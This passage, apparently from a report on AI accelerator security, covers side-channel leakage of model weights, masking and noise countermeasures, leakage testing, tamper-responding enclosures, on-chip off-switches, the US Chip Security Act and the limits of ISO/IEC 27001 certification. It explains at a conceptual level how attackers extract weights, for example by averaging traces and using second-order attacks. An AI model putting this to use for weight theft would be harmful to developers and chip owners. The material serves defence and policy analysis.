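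Adding noise also increases the chip's power use. Independent noise sources partly cancel one another, so producing ten times the noise of one source takes a hundred sources and a hundred times the power. The attacker can also repeat an input and average the traces, which reduces the noise and leaves the signal unchanged. In their far-field experiment, Horvath and colleagues averaged 500 traces for each input, which should reduce independent noise by a factor of about 22.

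Even so, a hundredfold increase can matter. Collecting the traces for BarraCUDA's larger attack took about ten days, and collecting a hundred times as many would take almost three years. Noise is also more effective when combined with masking. When noise dominates the signal, doubling the noise quadruples the number of traces an ordinary attack needs, but a second-order attack needs about sixteen times as many, because squaring the measurements also magnifies the noise.

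### What a leakage test can show

Running every possible attack on a new chip would take too long, so testers often use Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), which looks for any dependence on the data. They record one set of traces with the same input every time and another with random inputs. At each moment in the trace, they then compare the averages:

t = (μ_f − μ_r) / √(σ_f²/N_f + σ_r²/N_r)

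Here μ is the average signal, σ² is its variance and N is the number of traces, for the fixed set (f) and the random set (r). A score above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as leakage. Horvath and colleagues also ran the test with fixed and random weights, which shows more directly whether the weights affect the signal.

A pass means only that the testers found no difference with the number of traces they used. Suppose the averages differ by 0.1 and both variances are 1. With 1,000 traces in each set, t is 2.2 and the chip passes, but with 10,000, t rises to 7.1 and the same chip fails.

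Kurian and colleagues tested two versions of each layer on the Edge TPU, using 100,000 traces. This reduced the highest t-score in the second layer of a small network from 312 to 101, but the first layer only fell from 155 to 152. The researchers then trained eight very different versions. Most of the second layer now scored below the pass threshold of 4.5, although its peak was still slightly above, and the first layer peaked at 42. But this test used only 20,000 traces. Since t grows with the square root of the number of traces, the 42 would be about 94 with 100,000 traces, and some parts of the second layer that passed would probably fail.

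A chip can also pass the usual test and still be open to a second-order attack. BoMaNet showed no first-order leakage with 2 million traces, except at the start, when the chip loads the inputs. A second-order test of the whole design with 1 million traces found no leakage. Dubey and colleagues then tested 32 copies of the design's basic masked gate in isolation, at a lower clock speed, and found clear second-order leakage with 500,000 traces. Other attacks may use a better probe position or a profile learned from a second chip, and a single test covers neither.

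Failing the test doesn't prove that an attacker can extract weights. In the first layer, a high score may come largely from the inputs, which the attacker already knows. The test also checks each point in a trace separately, so in a trace with a million points, about seven would exceed the threshold by chance. Testers should repeat the measurement and see whether the same points fail again.

Neural networks take so long to run that thorough tests are difficult. Recording BoMaNet's 2 million traces took a week and produced 28 terabytes of data. Dubey and colleagues estimated that recording 100 million, a number used in tests of masked ciphers, would take about a year. For ModuloNET, they reduced the hidden layers from 1,024 neurons to 64 and tested the smaller network, arguing that it repeats the same operations as the full one. This argument is reasonable for a design with a single adder,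 but much less so for a GPU, where thousands of circuits work at the same time.

### Finding leaks before manufacture

A leak found in a finished chip may force the manufacturer to redesign and remake it. NIST's *Hardware Security* says that leakage can currently be measured accurately only after manufacture, from millions of power traces. NIST lists a proposed project to develop tools that estimate power leakage at each stage of the design, so that designers can compare options while changes are still cheap.

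Designers can already make a rough estimate of a chip's leakage by simulation. MaskedNet used a custom simulator that counted how many bits changed in each register at every clock cycle. A designer can run TVLA on these simulated traces, but they don't include glitches, which depend on how long signals take to pass through the gates. A simulation of the finished layout can include glitches, but it is much slower and can only be run late in the design.

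Mathematical proof is another option. For ModuloNET, Dubey and colleagues proved that their masked building blocks reveal no secret to an attacker who can observe one wire and every signal that feeds into it since the last register. The proof covers glitches but not some other physical effects, such as neighbouring wires disturbing each other. The chip also has to match the design that was proven. Design software normally simplifies circuits and could merge shares that must stay separate, so the team had to set it to leave the masked parts unchanged.

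### Protecting all the arithmetic or only the keys

Masking the small block that holds the keys adds much less area to a chip than masking the multipliers. If the key block takes up 1 per cent of the die and masking makes it six times larger, the die grows by 5 per cent. If the multipliers take up half the die and masking makes them three times larger, the die doubles in size. The H100 is already close to the largest die that a factory can print in one piece, so its designers would have to remove two thirds of the multipliers to make room for masking.

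The key block is also more urgent to protect, because a single key can decrypt a whole model. A chip can replace a key after a set number of uses, which limits how many traces an attacker can collect. But the weights stay the same for as long as the model is in use, so an attacker can keep collecting traces from every run.

But protecting the keys does not protect weights that the chip has already decrypted. A designer could mask only the layers that are easiest to attack. Kurian and colleagues took a similar approach with EfficientNet, using several versions of only the first two layers. The model file grew by 4 per cent, but running the model took 3.2 times as long. Because correlation analysis works layer by layer, protecting the first layer can delay the whole attack. Dubey and colleagues decided against protecting only some layers because improved attacks may reach deeper ones directly.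 Protecting only the early layers is even weaker for a model adapted from an open one, because the attacker may already roughly know those layers.

Masking all the arithmetic in a data-centre GPU is hard to justify at present. It would add overhead to every calculation, and an attacker would need long, close access to a chip that normally sits under a cooler in a guarded building. The case for masking is stronger for a camera or medical device with a small, valuable model, because the device's owner can measure it for months and existing kinds of masked hardware can run a network of that size.

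## Can a chip detect that it is being opened, and respond?

Masking and hiding make a chip's signals harder to read, but they don't stop someone from opening the package and probing the wiring. Devices that hold valuable keys, such as the security modules in banks, have for decades relied on tamper response, in which sensors in the enclosure detect an intrusion and trigger erasure of the keys. Several proposals would put AI accelerators in similar enclosures, to protect keys and weights and to stop owners from removing restrictions on the chips' use.

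### How a mesh detects a drill

The usual sensor is a mesh of thin conducting lines that covers every side of the circuit board. A monitoring circuit passes a small current through the lines. The resistance jumps if a drill cuts a line and drops if a tool connects two lines. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also describes meshes that measure capacitance, the amount of charge a conductor holds at a given voltage, which also changes when the conductor is damaged.

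IBM's cryptographic coprocessors are designed to detect tampering and erase their keys in response. In the late 1990s, IBM wrapped the processor and memory of its 4758 card in a flexible mesh and set them in resin. A battery keeps the sensors running when the card is unplugged. The keys are stored in memory that needs constant power, so the card can erase them by cutting the supply. Very cold memory can keep its contents for a while without power, so the card also treats extreme cold as an attack.

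A mesh's lines must be closer together than the width of the thinnest tool, and the mesh protects only what is inside it. In 2008, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson examined two payment terminals that were common in Britain. Both erased their keys when opened, but the connection to the customer's card ran outside the protected area, and the researchers could tap it without setting off the alarm. A mesh also doesn't protect against software flaws. In 2001, Bond and Clayton extracted keys from a 4758 by sending it a series of permitted commands.

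Radio waves can monitor the whole inside of a case instead of just its walls. A transmitter inside a metal case sends a signal that reflects off everything inside before reaching a receiver, so inserting a tool changes the reflections. This could suit a server because the case can have openings for air, but Petrie and Aarne note that the prototype they cite has only been tested with metal probes.

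According to Petrie and Aarne, four devices from IBM and Private Machines had the highest rating for physical protection under the FIPS 140 standard in April 2025, and nobody had publicly broken them. The companies publish little about how the devices work, so outsiders cannot judge how well they would resist a government laboratory. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably get through even the best current enclosures, but they find the cost per device hard to estimate.

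### Envelopes that form the key

Battery-powered sensors stop working when the battery runs down. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues avoided this problem in *B-TREPID* (2018) with an envelope whose mesh is also the source of the key. The lines and layers of a mesh vary slightly in manufacture, so no two meshes have exactly the same capacitances. When the device starts, it checks the mesh for broken or touching lines, measures the capacitances and uses them to calculate the key it needs to decrypt its firmware. A mesh like this is called a physical unclonable function (PUF), because even its manufacturer cannot make another one that gives the same values.

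The device calculates its key from the capacitances of the envelope around it, so it holds no stored key for an attacker to read while it is off. If someone drills through the envelope, the capacitances change and the device can no longer calculate the key.

Heat and ageing also change the capacitances slightly, so the device has to correct small errors. In a very simple scheme, it uses five bits from the mesh for each bit of the key. At manufacture, the mesh gives 01101 and the key bit is 1. The device stores the pattern 10010, which turns 01101 into 11111 when the two are combined with XOR. Later, it combines each new measurement with the stored pattern and takes the majority:

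| | Bits from the mesh | After XOR with 10010 | Key bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At manufacture | 01101 | 11111 | 1 |
| Heat has changed one bit | 01001 | 11011 | 1 |
| Drilling has changed three bits | 10111 | 00101 | 0, which is wrong |

Real designs use more efficient codes but face the same trade-off. More error correction makes the device more reliable, but also lets it recover the key after more damage. The damage must also spoil many bits of the key, because an attacker can try every combination of a few unknown bits. Twenty unknown bits have only about a million combinations, compared with about 10²⁴ for 80.

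Petrie and Aarne also note that a PUF alone may be too slow to stop an attack on a running device, because calculating the key can take seconds, whereas active sensors respond in about a millisecond. They add that an attacker might read the key from the wires and registers it passes through when the device uses it, and suggest arranging these parts so that nobody can reach them without first destroying the envelope.

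### Why an accelerator is hard to enclose

A cryptographic coprocessor uses little power, so its heat can escape through the resin and the mesh. Nvidia's B200 GPU produces up to 1,200 watts. The temperature difference across a layer that this heat has to pass through is

ΔT = P × d / (k × A)

where P is the power, d the layer's thickness, k its thermal conductivity and A its area. Suppose a designer puts a plastic film 0.1 mm thick between the chip and its cooler. With a conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree and about 1,600 mm² of silicon, the difference would be 375 °C, which would destroy the chip. A film that conducts heat ten times better would still add almost 38 °C.

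The alternative is to put the cooler inside the enclosure and let the heat out some other way. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. Radio sensors could check the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through the wall, or a closed loop inside could transfer heat to a second loop at the boundary. The two-loop design leaves the fewest openings but adds parts that can fail.

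Repair is another problem, because opening the enclosure for maintenance gives an attacker the same opportunity. If 5 per cent of accelerators need repair each year and fail independently, the chance that an enclosure with n of them needs opening within a year is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

That is 5 per cent for one accelerator, 34 per cent for eight and over 97 per cent for 72, the number in one of Nvidia's large racks. An operator could instead include spares and leave the failed units in place. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be simpler in Nvidia's rack, where every GPU connects to central switches, than in Google's TPU networks, where a failed chip leaves a hole in a grid.

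False alarms do more harm when the device responds by destroying something. A sensor that takes one reading every millisecond takes 86.4 million a day, so even if only one in a million is wrong, it will raise about 86 false alarms a day. The device can wait for several suspicious readings in a row before it reacts, but this gives an attacker more time. Waiting also helps less when the false readings share a cause, such as a GPU that heats up whenever a new job starts.

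### Choosing where to put the boundary

Any data that leaves the enclosure needs encryption, or an attacker can tap it outside. A boundary close to the die has the most data crossing it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting a byte and protecting it against changes takes about 75 operations, and the H100 can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. The share of its computing power needed is therefore

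75 × bytes per second / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

For the 3 terabytes a second between the H100 and its HBM, this comes to about 11 per cent. It is about 3 per cent for NVLink and 0.5 per cent for PCIe. Adding these up gives a rough comparison:

| Boundary around | Links that need encryption | Share of computing power | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The die | HBM, NVLink, PCIe | 15 per cent | Very little room for sensors |
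| The package | NVLink, PCIe | 4 per cent | Heat has to pass through the sensors |
| The board | NVLink, PCIe | 4 per cent | Air or liquid has to pass through the wall |
| The rack | PCIe traffic to the wider network | 0.5 per cent | Frequent repairs, and one break-in exposes every GPU |

Dedicated encryption circuits would do this work without slowing the model down, but they would take up area and power.

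Large enclosures are quicker to develop because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip, but they have more surface to protect. A boundary at the chip has the advantage that the manufacturer can add it early, before anyone in the supply chain can tamper with the product. Petrie and Aarne favour combining a small boundary with a larger one around it, which would make it harder to get tools to the chip.

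### Erasing a secret is easier than disabling a chip

A key is only a few dozen bytes long, so a device can erase it almost instantly. Erasing model weights takes longer. A Rubin GPU would need about 13 milliseconds to overwrite 288 GB of HBM at full speed, and it would have to keep working during the attack. If the weights in HBM were encrypted, erasing the key would be enough to make them unreadable.

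Erasing the key doesn't work against an owner who wants to remove a restriction rather than steal a secret, because the chip's multipliers still work without the key. A designer can make the chip depend on the key, for example by encrypting firmware that the chip needs to run. But many chips use the same firmware, and Petrie and Aarne point out that a single leak by an employee of the manufacturer could unlock them all.

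The more reliable response is to damage the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

- Capacitors could send an excessive voltage into important circuits. A manufacturer could add them to an existing accelerator without changing the die.
- Antifuses are tiny elements that start disconnected and form a permanent connection when they receive a high voltage. Thousands or millions of them could make the chip unusable, but designers would have to build them into the silicon.
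- A reactive material on the chip's surface could destroy it with heat. Petrie and Aarne call this option more experimental.

With any of these, a false alarm destroys an expensive accelerator. A customer who can reload an erased key from a backup will tolerate far more false alarms than one who has to buy a new GPU.

### A guarantee processor inside an enclosure

Petrie and Aarne wrote their study for ARIA, a British research funding agency, as part of a proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). FlexHEG would let AI developers prove how they use their accelerators without revealing their models. For instance, a developer could prove that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation.

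In this design, a small guarantee processor monitors the accelerator and checks its work against a set of rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. The guarantee processor can sign a certificate that the accelerator followed the rules, so the underlying data never has to leave the machine. It accepts new rules only if the agreed parties approve them.

The guarantee processor could be part of the accelerator's die or memory, or replace a component on the board. Petrie and Aarne consider the network interface controller promising because it handles the data that accelerators in different machines exchange. Operators can also swap it without redesigning the GPU. In what they call an interlock design, all data and instructions for the accelerator have to pass through a component that the guarantee processor monitors. The processor could then block a forbidden job instead of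 just recording it. It could also limit which accelerators work together by controlling the encryption keys for these links.

Governments that don't trust each other would need evidence that the guarantee processor has no hidden functions. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and comparing it with images of randomly chosen chips, which is much more practical for a small processor than for a GPU. Another option is to use three processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority result.

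FlexHEG is at an early stage. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use, but it doesn't include a secure enclosure for a data-centre GPU. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classes the design as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari also notes that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much the accelerator would slow down if the processor checked everything going in and out.

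Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, mainly through parts that operators could add to existing accelerators. They estimated that if manufacturers had to build the design into new chips, it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years before those chips replaced older ones in the most advanced AI development.

### Thousands of small locks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a way to restrict a chip that doesn't rely on one enclosure. Thousands of small security blocks, spread across the die, would each control a simple but essential function, such as routing data. Each block works only while it has a valid licence:

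1. The block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use.
2. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the function it controls.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. An attacker can't reuse an old licence because each one is valid only for a single 128-bit random number, which is extremely unlikely to repeat. The block needs only the authoriser's public key, which is part of its wiring, so it contains no secret for an attacker to steal.

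Petrie estimates that the signature check takes about 9,000 gates, which brings each block to less than 40,000 transistors. At 40,000 each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari considers 40,000 a tight limit once designers add fault detectors and side-channel protection, though side-channel protection matters less for blocks that hold no secret. Even if each block needed ten times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would use 5 per cent of the H100's total, and 1,000 would use 0.5 per cent.

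The design's strength comes from numbers. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of success with each block, the chance of succeeding with 1,000 in a row would be

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or 1 in 23,000. This assumes that every block is a separate problem. A design flaw common to all of them, or a stolen authorisation key, would remove that advantage. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several block designs on each chip, using different keys for different batches, and requiring several parties to sign each licence.

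Petrie's main concern is a secret group with a budget of perhaps $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A state that attacks its chips openly is a more ambitious case. The proposal exists only on paper, so nobody has measured how the blocks behave in silicon.

Such a system would also be demanding to run. Petrie calculates that if a million chips had 1,000 blocks each and every block needed two licences a day, the authoriser would have to sign 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Petrie suggests making licences valid for days so that chips keep working when the network is down, but a power cut would still reset every allowance to zero.

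### Whether evidence of tampering is enough

Ansari argues that designers should not aim for tamper-proof chips. Against companies and well-funded groups, it is enough to make getting around a restriction cost more than complying with it. A state could alter individual chips in a specialised laboratory, but altering thousands would be impractical, and the protection should ensure that such an attack leaves traces. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material. The argument draws on *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the American think tank CNAS.

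Inspectors don't have to check every chip. Suppose they examine 300 at random and recognise every altered one. If the owner has altered 1 per cent of the chips, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the owner has altered only 1 chip in 10,000, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. Inspections therefore work well for enforcing a limit on total computation, because an owner would gain little by altering a few chips. They protect weights or a shared key poorly, since a thief may need only one chip and will already have the secret by the time an inspector sees the damage.

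Tamper evidence also works only if inspectors can reach the chips and the owner has something to lose. Smuggled chips meet neither condition, and a government that has openly left an agreement can refuse to let inspectors in. For these cases, Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure to disable the accelerator before an attacker can remove the restriction. They agree with Ansari that tamper evidence is enough to verify past use, and that it is probably quicker and simpler to build. Seals and data centres' existing cameras could provide some of this evidence.

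The disagreement is therefore mainly about what to do where inspectors can't go. Ansari's answer is weak there, but the stronger protection does not yet exist for accelerators, and Petrie and Aarne themselves think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures now on sale. Until someone builds and tests an enclosure for a GPU, it would be unwise for a treaty to depend on one. Inspections can start sooner, and stronger protection can still be added later.

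Ansari sees a greater danger in a state inserting a hidden weakness during design or manufacture, because the weakness would affect every chip at once. No enclosure would detect it. Inspectors would have to take sample chips apart and compare them with the approved design, which is still very difficult for a whole GPU.

### Who would control the switch

Customers would have to pay for this protection. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that customers might accept an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent in normal circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent if there were support at the highest level. For a data centre with $10 billion of accelerators, 5 per cent would be $500 million.

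Monitoring could also reveal trade secrets or what a company's customers are doing. FlexHEG reduces this risk by checking data locally, but someone still has to decide which queries the guarantee processor may answer. Ansari warns that stronger privacy usually means weaker verification.

The most serious objection is to the power to switch chips off remotely. Most advanced chips depend on a few countries, above all the United States, and buyers elsewhere would have to trust those countries not to use the switch in an unrelated dispute. An authoritarian government could use the same power against its opponents, and large AI companies might lobby for rules that shut out smaller rivals. Requiring approval from several governments would make abuse harder, but Ansari notes that nobody has worked out in detail how this would work.

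The switch also makes its authorisation keys a target. Anyone who stole them could unlock the chips, and anyone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in different places. A milder response would also limit the damage from mistakes. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a GPU without a valid licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance instead of stopping altogether.

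### The US Chip Security Act

Congress is considering a much more modest requirement in the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 and meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would allow inspections, statements from companies or location signals from the chips.

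A location check can use the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and returns it, and the server measures the time t. If c is the speed of light, the distance can be no more than

d = c × t / 2

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km from it. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because the network may have caused the delay. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The check depends on tamper protection because it locates whichever device holds the signing key, which may not be the chip if an attacker has extracted the key.

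The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

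*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. The bill lists "periodic" inspections as one option, and Rehman objects that owners could move chips before an inspection they expect. This is a serious weakness for any system that relies on evidence of tampering, although the bill's wording would also permit inspections at short notice. Rehman, who has no legal training, also criticises the bill's deadline of one year after enactment.

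In early December, supporters of the Chip Security Act were trying to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed this on 3 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text of the defence bill, released on 8 December, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The article does not name the Chip Security Act, but Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of other media reports, lists it among the measures in the text. As of 9 December, both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill.

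The March version would require a way to verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect. It would not force manufacturers to build secure enclosures or off-switches. Software that checks a chip's location could meet the requirement, but tamper-responding enclosures for data-centre GPUs do not yet exist and would have to be developed by then.

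## What does an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate say about a chip?

Most buyers can't measure a chip's emissions or open its package, so they rely partly on their suppliers' certificates. The best known in information security is ISO/IEC 27001. *ISO 27001*, a guide from the security company Bright Defense, cites a 2024 survey that counted 96,709 valid certificates covering 179,877 sites. According to *Accelerating Innovation and Building Trust With Certification to ISO/IEC 27001* (2025), a guide from the British certification company BSI, critical infrastructure organisations in India are legally required to demonstrate compliance with the standard.

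An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate means that an outside auditor has checked how an organisation manages its information risks, not that anyone has tested its chips.

### What the auditors check

The standard itself, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Information security management system — Requirements* (2022), sets out what an information security management system (ISMS) must include. An ISMS consists of the policies and processes by which an organisation manages its information risks. The requirements are the same for a chip factory and a law firm, so they contain nothing specific to silicon. An organisation that wants a certificate has to do the following:

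1. Define the scope. The organisation decides which activities and sites the ISMS covers, taking into account how they depend on work done elsewhere.
2. Assess the risks. It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It then lists the ways in which information within the scope could leak, change or become unavailable, and judges how likely and how harmful each would be.
3. Choose controls, which are measures that change a risk, such as a lock, a rule or a device. It compares its choice with the list in Annex A of the standard to make sure that nothing necessary is missing.
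4. Write a Statement of Applicability. This lists the necessary controls, the reasons for them and whether they are in place. It also gives a reason for leaving out any control in Annex A.
5. Audit the system. The organisation carries out internal audits and its managers review the results. A certification company then conducts its own audit.

Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit at least once a year and a full one before renewal. Certification companies follow a separate standard, ISO/IEC 27006-1. CQI's *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification* (2024), an article based on the views of the standard's co-editor, explains that auditors look at the boundary of the ISMS, the risk assessment and how the Statement of Applicability follows from that assessment. The standard also suggests which controls auditors might check by visual inspection or system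 testing.

Such a test might show that a former employee's password no longer works. The organisation largely decides what counts as a pass. iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Security techniques — Guidelines for the assessment of information security controls* summarises a related guideline, in which assessors judge controls against criteria based on the organisation's own security requirements.

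A certified organisation can also have weaknesses it knows about and has decided not to fix. ISO/IEC 27006-1 (ISO, 2024) includes "retaining the risk by informed choice" among the possible ways to treat a risk. The person responsible for the risk must approve this decision. ISO also warns in the same document that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

Certification companies don't let their customers present the certificate as a product test. Bureau Veritas tells them that the certification mark covers their management system, not their products. NQA bans the mark from products and packaging, and BSI's *Management System Standard Certification* forbids putting it on products.

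### What Annex A says about hardware

Annex A of the 2022 edition lists 93 controls in four groups: 37 organisational, 8 for people, 14 physical and 34 technological. That edition was still current at the end of August 2026, according to Bright Defense. Its one amendment, published in February 2024, deals with climate action (ISO, 2024). The amendment is one page long (IEC, 2024) and adds no controls for hardware.

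Most controls are only a sentence long. The one for equipment siting is "Equipment shall be sited securely and protected." The detailed advice is in a companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, which India has adopted without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection — Information Security Controls* (2022). Auditors certify against ISO/IEC 27001, which uses "shall" for its requirements. The advice in ISO/IEC 27002 uses "should", and an organisation can depart from it if it deals with the risk in another way.

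ISO/IEC 27002 advises organisations to protect equipment that processes confidential information against leakage through electromagnetic emanation. This advice is one of nine points on equipment siting. It sets no limit on the signal and describes no test. It applies to equipment that the organisation itself uses, such as a server in a design office, rather than the products it sells.

NIST's catalogue of security controls has a separate control for emissions, PE-19. Open Security Architecture maps it to three controls in Annex A, including one on equipment siting. A separate control is harder to overlook, but the choice of protection still depends on the organisation's policies and risk tolerance.

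Some titles in Annex A could mislead a chip designer. "Data masking" means obscuring sensitive details in records, such as customers' names, not splitting numbers into random shares. "Data leakage prevention" mainly concerns people or programs that send information out of the organisation.

Several other controls are also relevant to chips:

| Control | What an auditor can examine | What remains untested in the chip |
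|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Locks, alarms, entry records and rules for secure areas | How long the chip resists someone who gets past them |
| Equipment siting | Where machines stand and who can reach them | How far away an attacker can pick up a usable signal |
| Supplier security | Contracts, supplier reviews and evidence that parts are genuine | Whether a genuine part leaks |
| Cryptography | Rules and records for creating, storing, replacing and destroying keys | Whether the chip reveals a key while using it |
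| Secure development | Design reviews, test plans and results | Resistance to probes, faults and opened packages, unless the organisation chose to test it |
| Disposal | Records of erased or destroyed storage | Whether secrets remain in parts that nobody can erase |

The physical controls are most useful in a data centre. ISO/IEC 27002 advises operators to avoid unsupervised work in secure areas, supervise maintenance staff and check repaired equipment for tampering before reusing it. These precautions could stop a technician from fitting a memory interposer. For critical systems, the standard also recommends regular searches for unauthorised devices attached to cables, but searching only the cables would miss an interposer in a memory socket.

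An operator's certificate is relevant to confidential computing because Intel and AMD leave protection against physical attacks to whoever guards the servers. An auditor can confirm that the operator has rules for supervising technicians and appears to follow them. This helps a customer who worries about a dishonest employee, but not one who distrusts the operator itself.

ISO/IEC 27002 recommends that customers obtain evidence that a supplier's products are genuine, work as expected and have no unwanted features. This evidence can include anti-tamper labels, digital signatures and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. The standard also mentions formal evaluation of products under schemes such as Common Criteria. But it adds that customers usually can't inspect a supplier's quality control, and that they can make "reliable judgments" based on the supplier's reputation.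 This is poor advice for side channels, because a buyer who judged Nvidia's Jetson boards by the company's reputation would not have discovered that they leak weights.

For development, the standard recommends reviewing designs against known attacks. It lists tamper resistance as one possible technique, such as a device that deletes its memory. However, the tests it describes are mostly for software, such as code reviews and scans for insecure settings, and a company could run all of them without recording a power trace.

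The disposal control covers equipment that contains storage media, and requires the owner to check that sensitive data and licensed software are gone. In a camera, the obvious place to check is the memory chip that holds the model. In a data-centre GPU, the HBM loses its contents without power, but the identity key in the fuses is permanent. An operator who sells old GPUs therefore passes on their keys too, and may want the matching certificates revoked in case someone extracts the keys.

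### A certified camera maker whose model leaks

In this invented example, a company makes security cameras that recognise faces, and has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for "the design and development of cameras at the head office". It spent €2 million developing its neural network and sells 50,000 cameras a year, all with the same weights. A competitor buys one, holds a probe over the chip and recovers a working copy of the network. The network is small, like those that researchers have copied from microcontrollers, so the competitor doesn't face the difficulties that limited BarraCUDA to the first layers.

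The company can keep its certificate because the certificate covers work at the head office, and the model was stolen from a customer's camera somewhere else. The office's locks, passwords and staff training may all be in order.

The company can't leave out the model's weights as easily, because it developed them at the head office, which is within the scope. The risk assessment therefore has to consider how they might leak. ISO/IEC 27001 also requires organisations to collect and analyse information about threats, so a good auditor could ask why the company had not considered published attacks on similar chips. If the company has no good answer, the auditor can record a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement), which the company then has to correct.

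But the company can correct its risk assessment without changing the camera. Suppose it estimates the chance of such a theft at 1 per cent a year and the loss at €2 million. The expected loss is

0.01 × €2,000,000 = €20,000 a year

A chip with better protection would cost €4 more per camera, or €200,000 a year. Even if the chip removed the risk completely, it would pay for itself only if the chance of theft were above 10 per cent a year. The company accepts the risk, the responsible manager signs the decision, and the auditor has no reason to object as long as the decision follows the company's own criteria.

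The 1 per cent figure is a guess, and nobody has to check it by measurement. An auditor examines the company's test results, but there are none for leakage if the company never planned a leakage test. A laboratory might have found that a competitor could copy the model in a week, and 1 per cent would then have looked far too low.

ISO/IEC 27001 also doesn't specify how capable an attacker the company has to withstand. A camera maker that protects its model only against office burglars can hold the same certificate as one that protects it against a well-equipped laboratory. In a product evaluation, by contrast, a testing laboratory checks a particular version of a product against stated requirements, and some schemes also specify how much skill, time and equipment the attacker has.

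After the theft, the company has to respond to the incident, learn from it and reconsider the risk. The certification company can carry out a special audit, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the company has neglected its duties, for example if its Statement of Applicability listed a leakage test that nobody had done. But a company that reviews the case properly may decide to accept the risk again and keep its certificate.

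The result could be different if the company rented out its cameras instead of selling them. Annex A requires protection for off-site assets. For equipment permanently installed elsewhere, such as cash machines, ISO/IEC 27002 recommends "physical access and tamper proofing controls". A rented camera would be harder to leave out of the scope because it still belongs to the company, although renting it out would not change how much the chip leaks.

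### When the certificate can cover the chip

A company can still use its ISMS to protect its chips. ISO/IEC 27001 states that Annex A is not exhaustive, and that organisations can design their own controls or take them from any source. The camera maker could require a laboratory to test every new chip for leakage with a million traces before the product goes on sale. Once this control is in the Statement of Applicability, an auditor can ask for the laboratory's report and check that the company acted on it.

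BSI writes that certification to such standards helps organisations improve the security of their solutions. This is plausible if a company includes its products in the scope and takes the risk assessment seriously. Regular audits can also stop managers from quietly dropping an expensive test when a product is late. But security improves because the company chose to run the test, and another company with the same certificate may have chosen not to.

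The certificate also doesn't cover the quality of the test. According to CQI, a certificate can refer to controls from sources other than Annex A, but must not imply that the organisation conforms to those sources. Audit teams can include technical experts, but their job is to assess the management system, not to repeat the laboratory's measurements.

A buyer can learn much more from the scope and the Statement of Applicability than from the certificate alone. For a chip or camera, the buyer should check whether the scope includes product design and key loading, and whether the risk assessment considers an attacker who owns the device. ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't require companies to publish the Statement of Applicability or the risk assessment, so the buyer may have to ask for them under a confidentiality agreement. A large customer can also write security requirements, independent test reports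 and a right to audit into the contract, all of which ISO/IEC 27002 suggests.

### Protecting designs and keys before the chip is sold

The strongest argument for certifying chip companies is that stealing files may be much cheaper than attacking silicon. An employee with access to a GPU's netlist could copy it in far less time than a laboratory would need to reconstruct it from the finished chip. A thief with the layout file would also not need to delayer and image the chip.

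Annex A suits this problem well. Its control on access to source code covers software, but ISO/IEC 27002 extends the advice to designs, specifications and test plans, which for a chip company would include netlists and layout files. ISO/IEC 27002 recommends giving access only to people whose work requires it and recording every access and change. It also warns that people who resign or lose their jobs "can be tempted to collect information for future use", and recommends reviewing their access before they leave.

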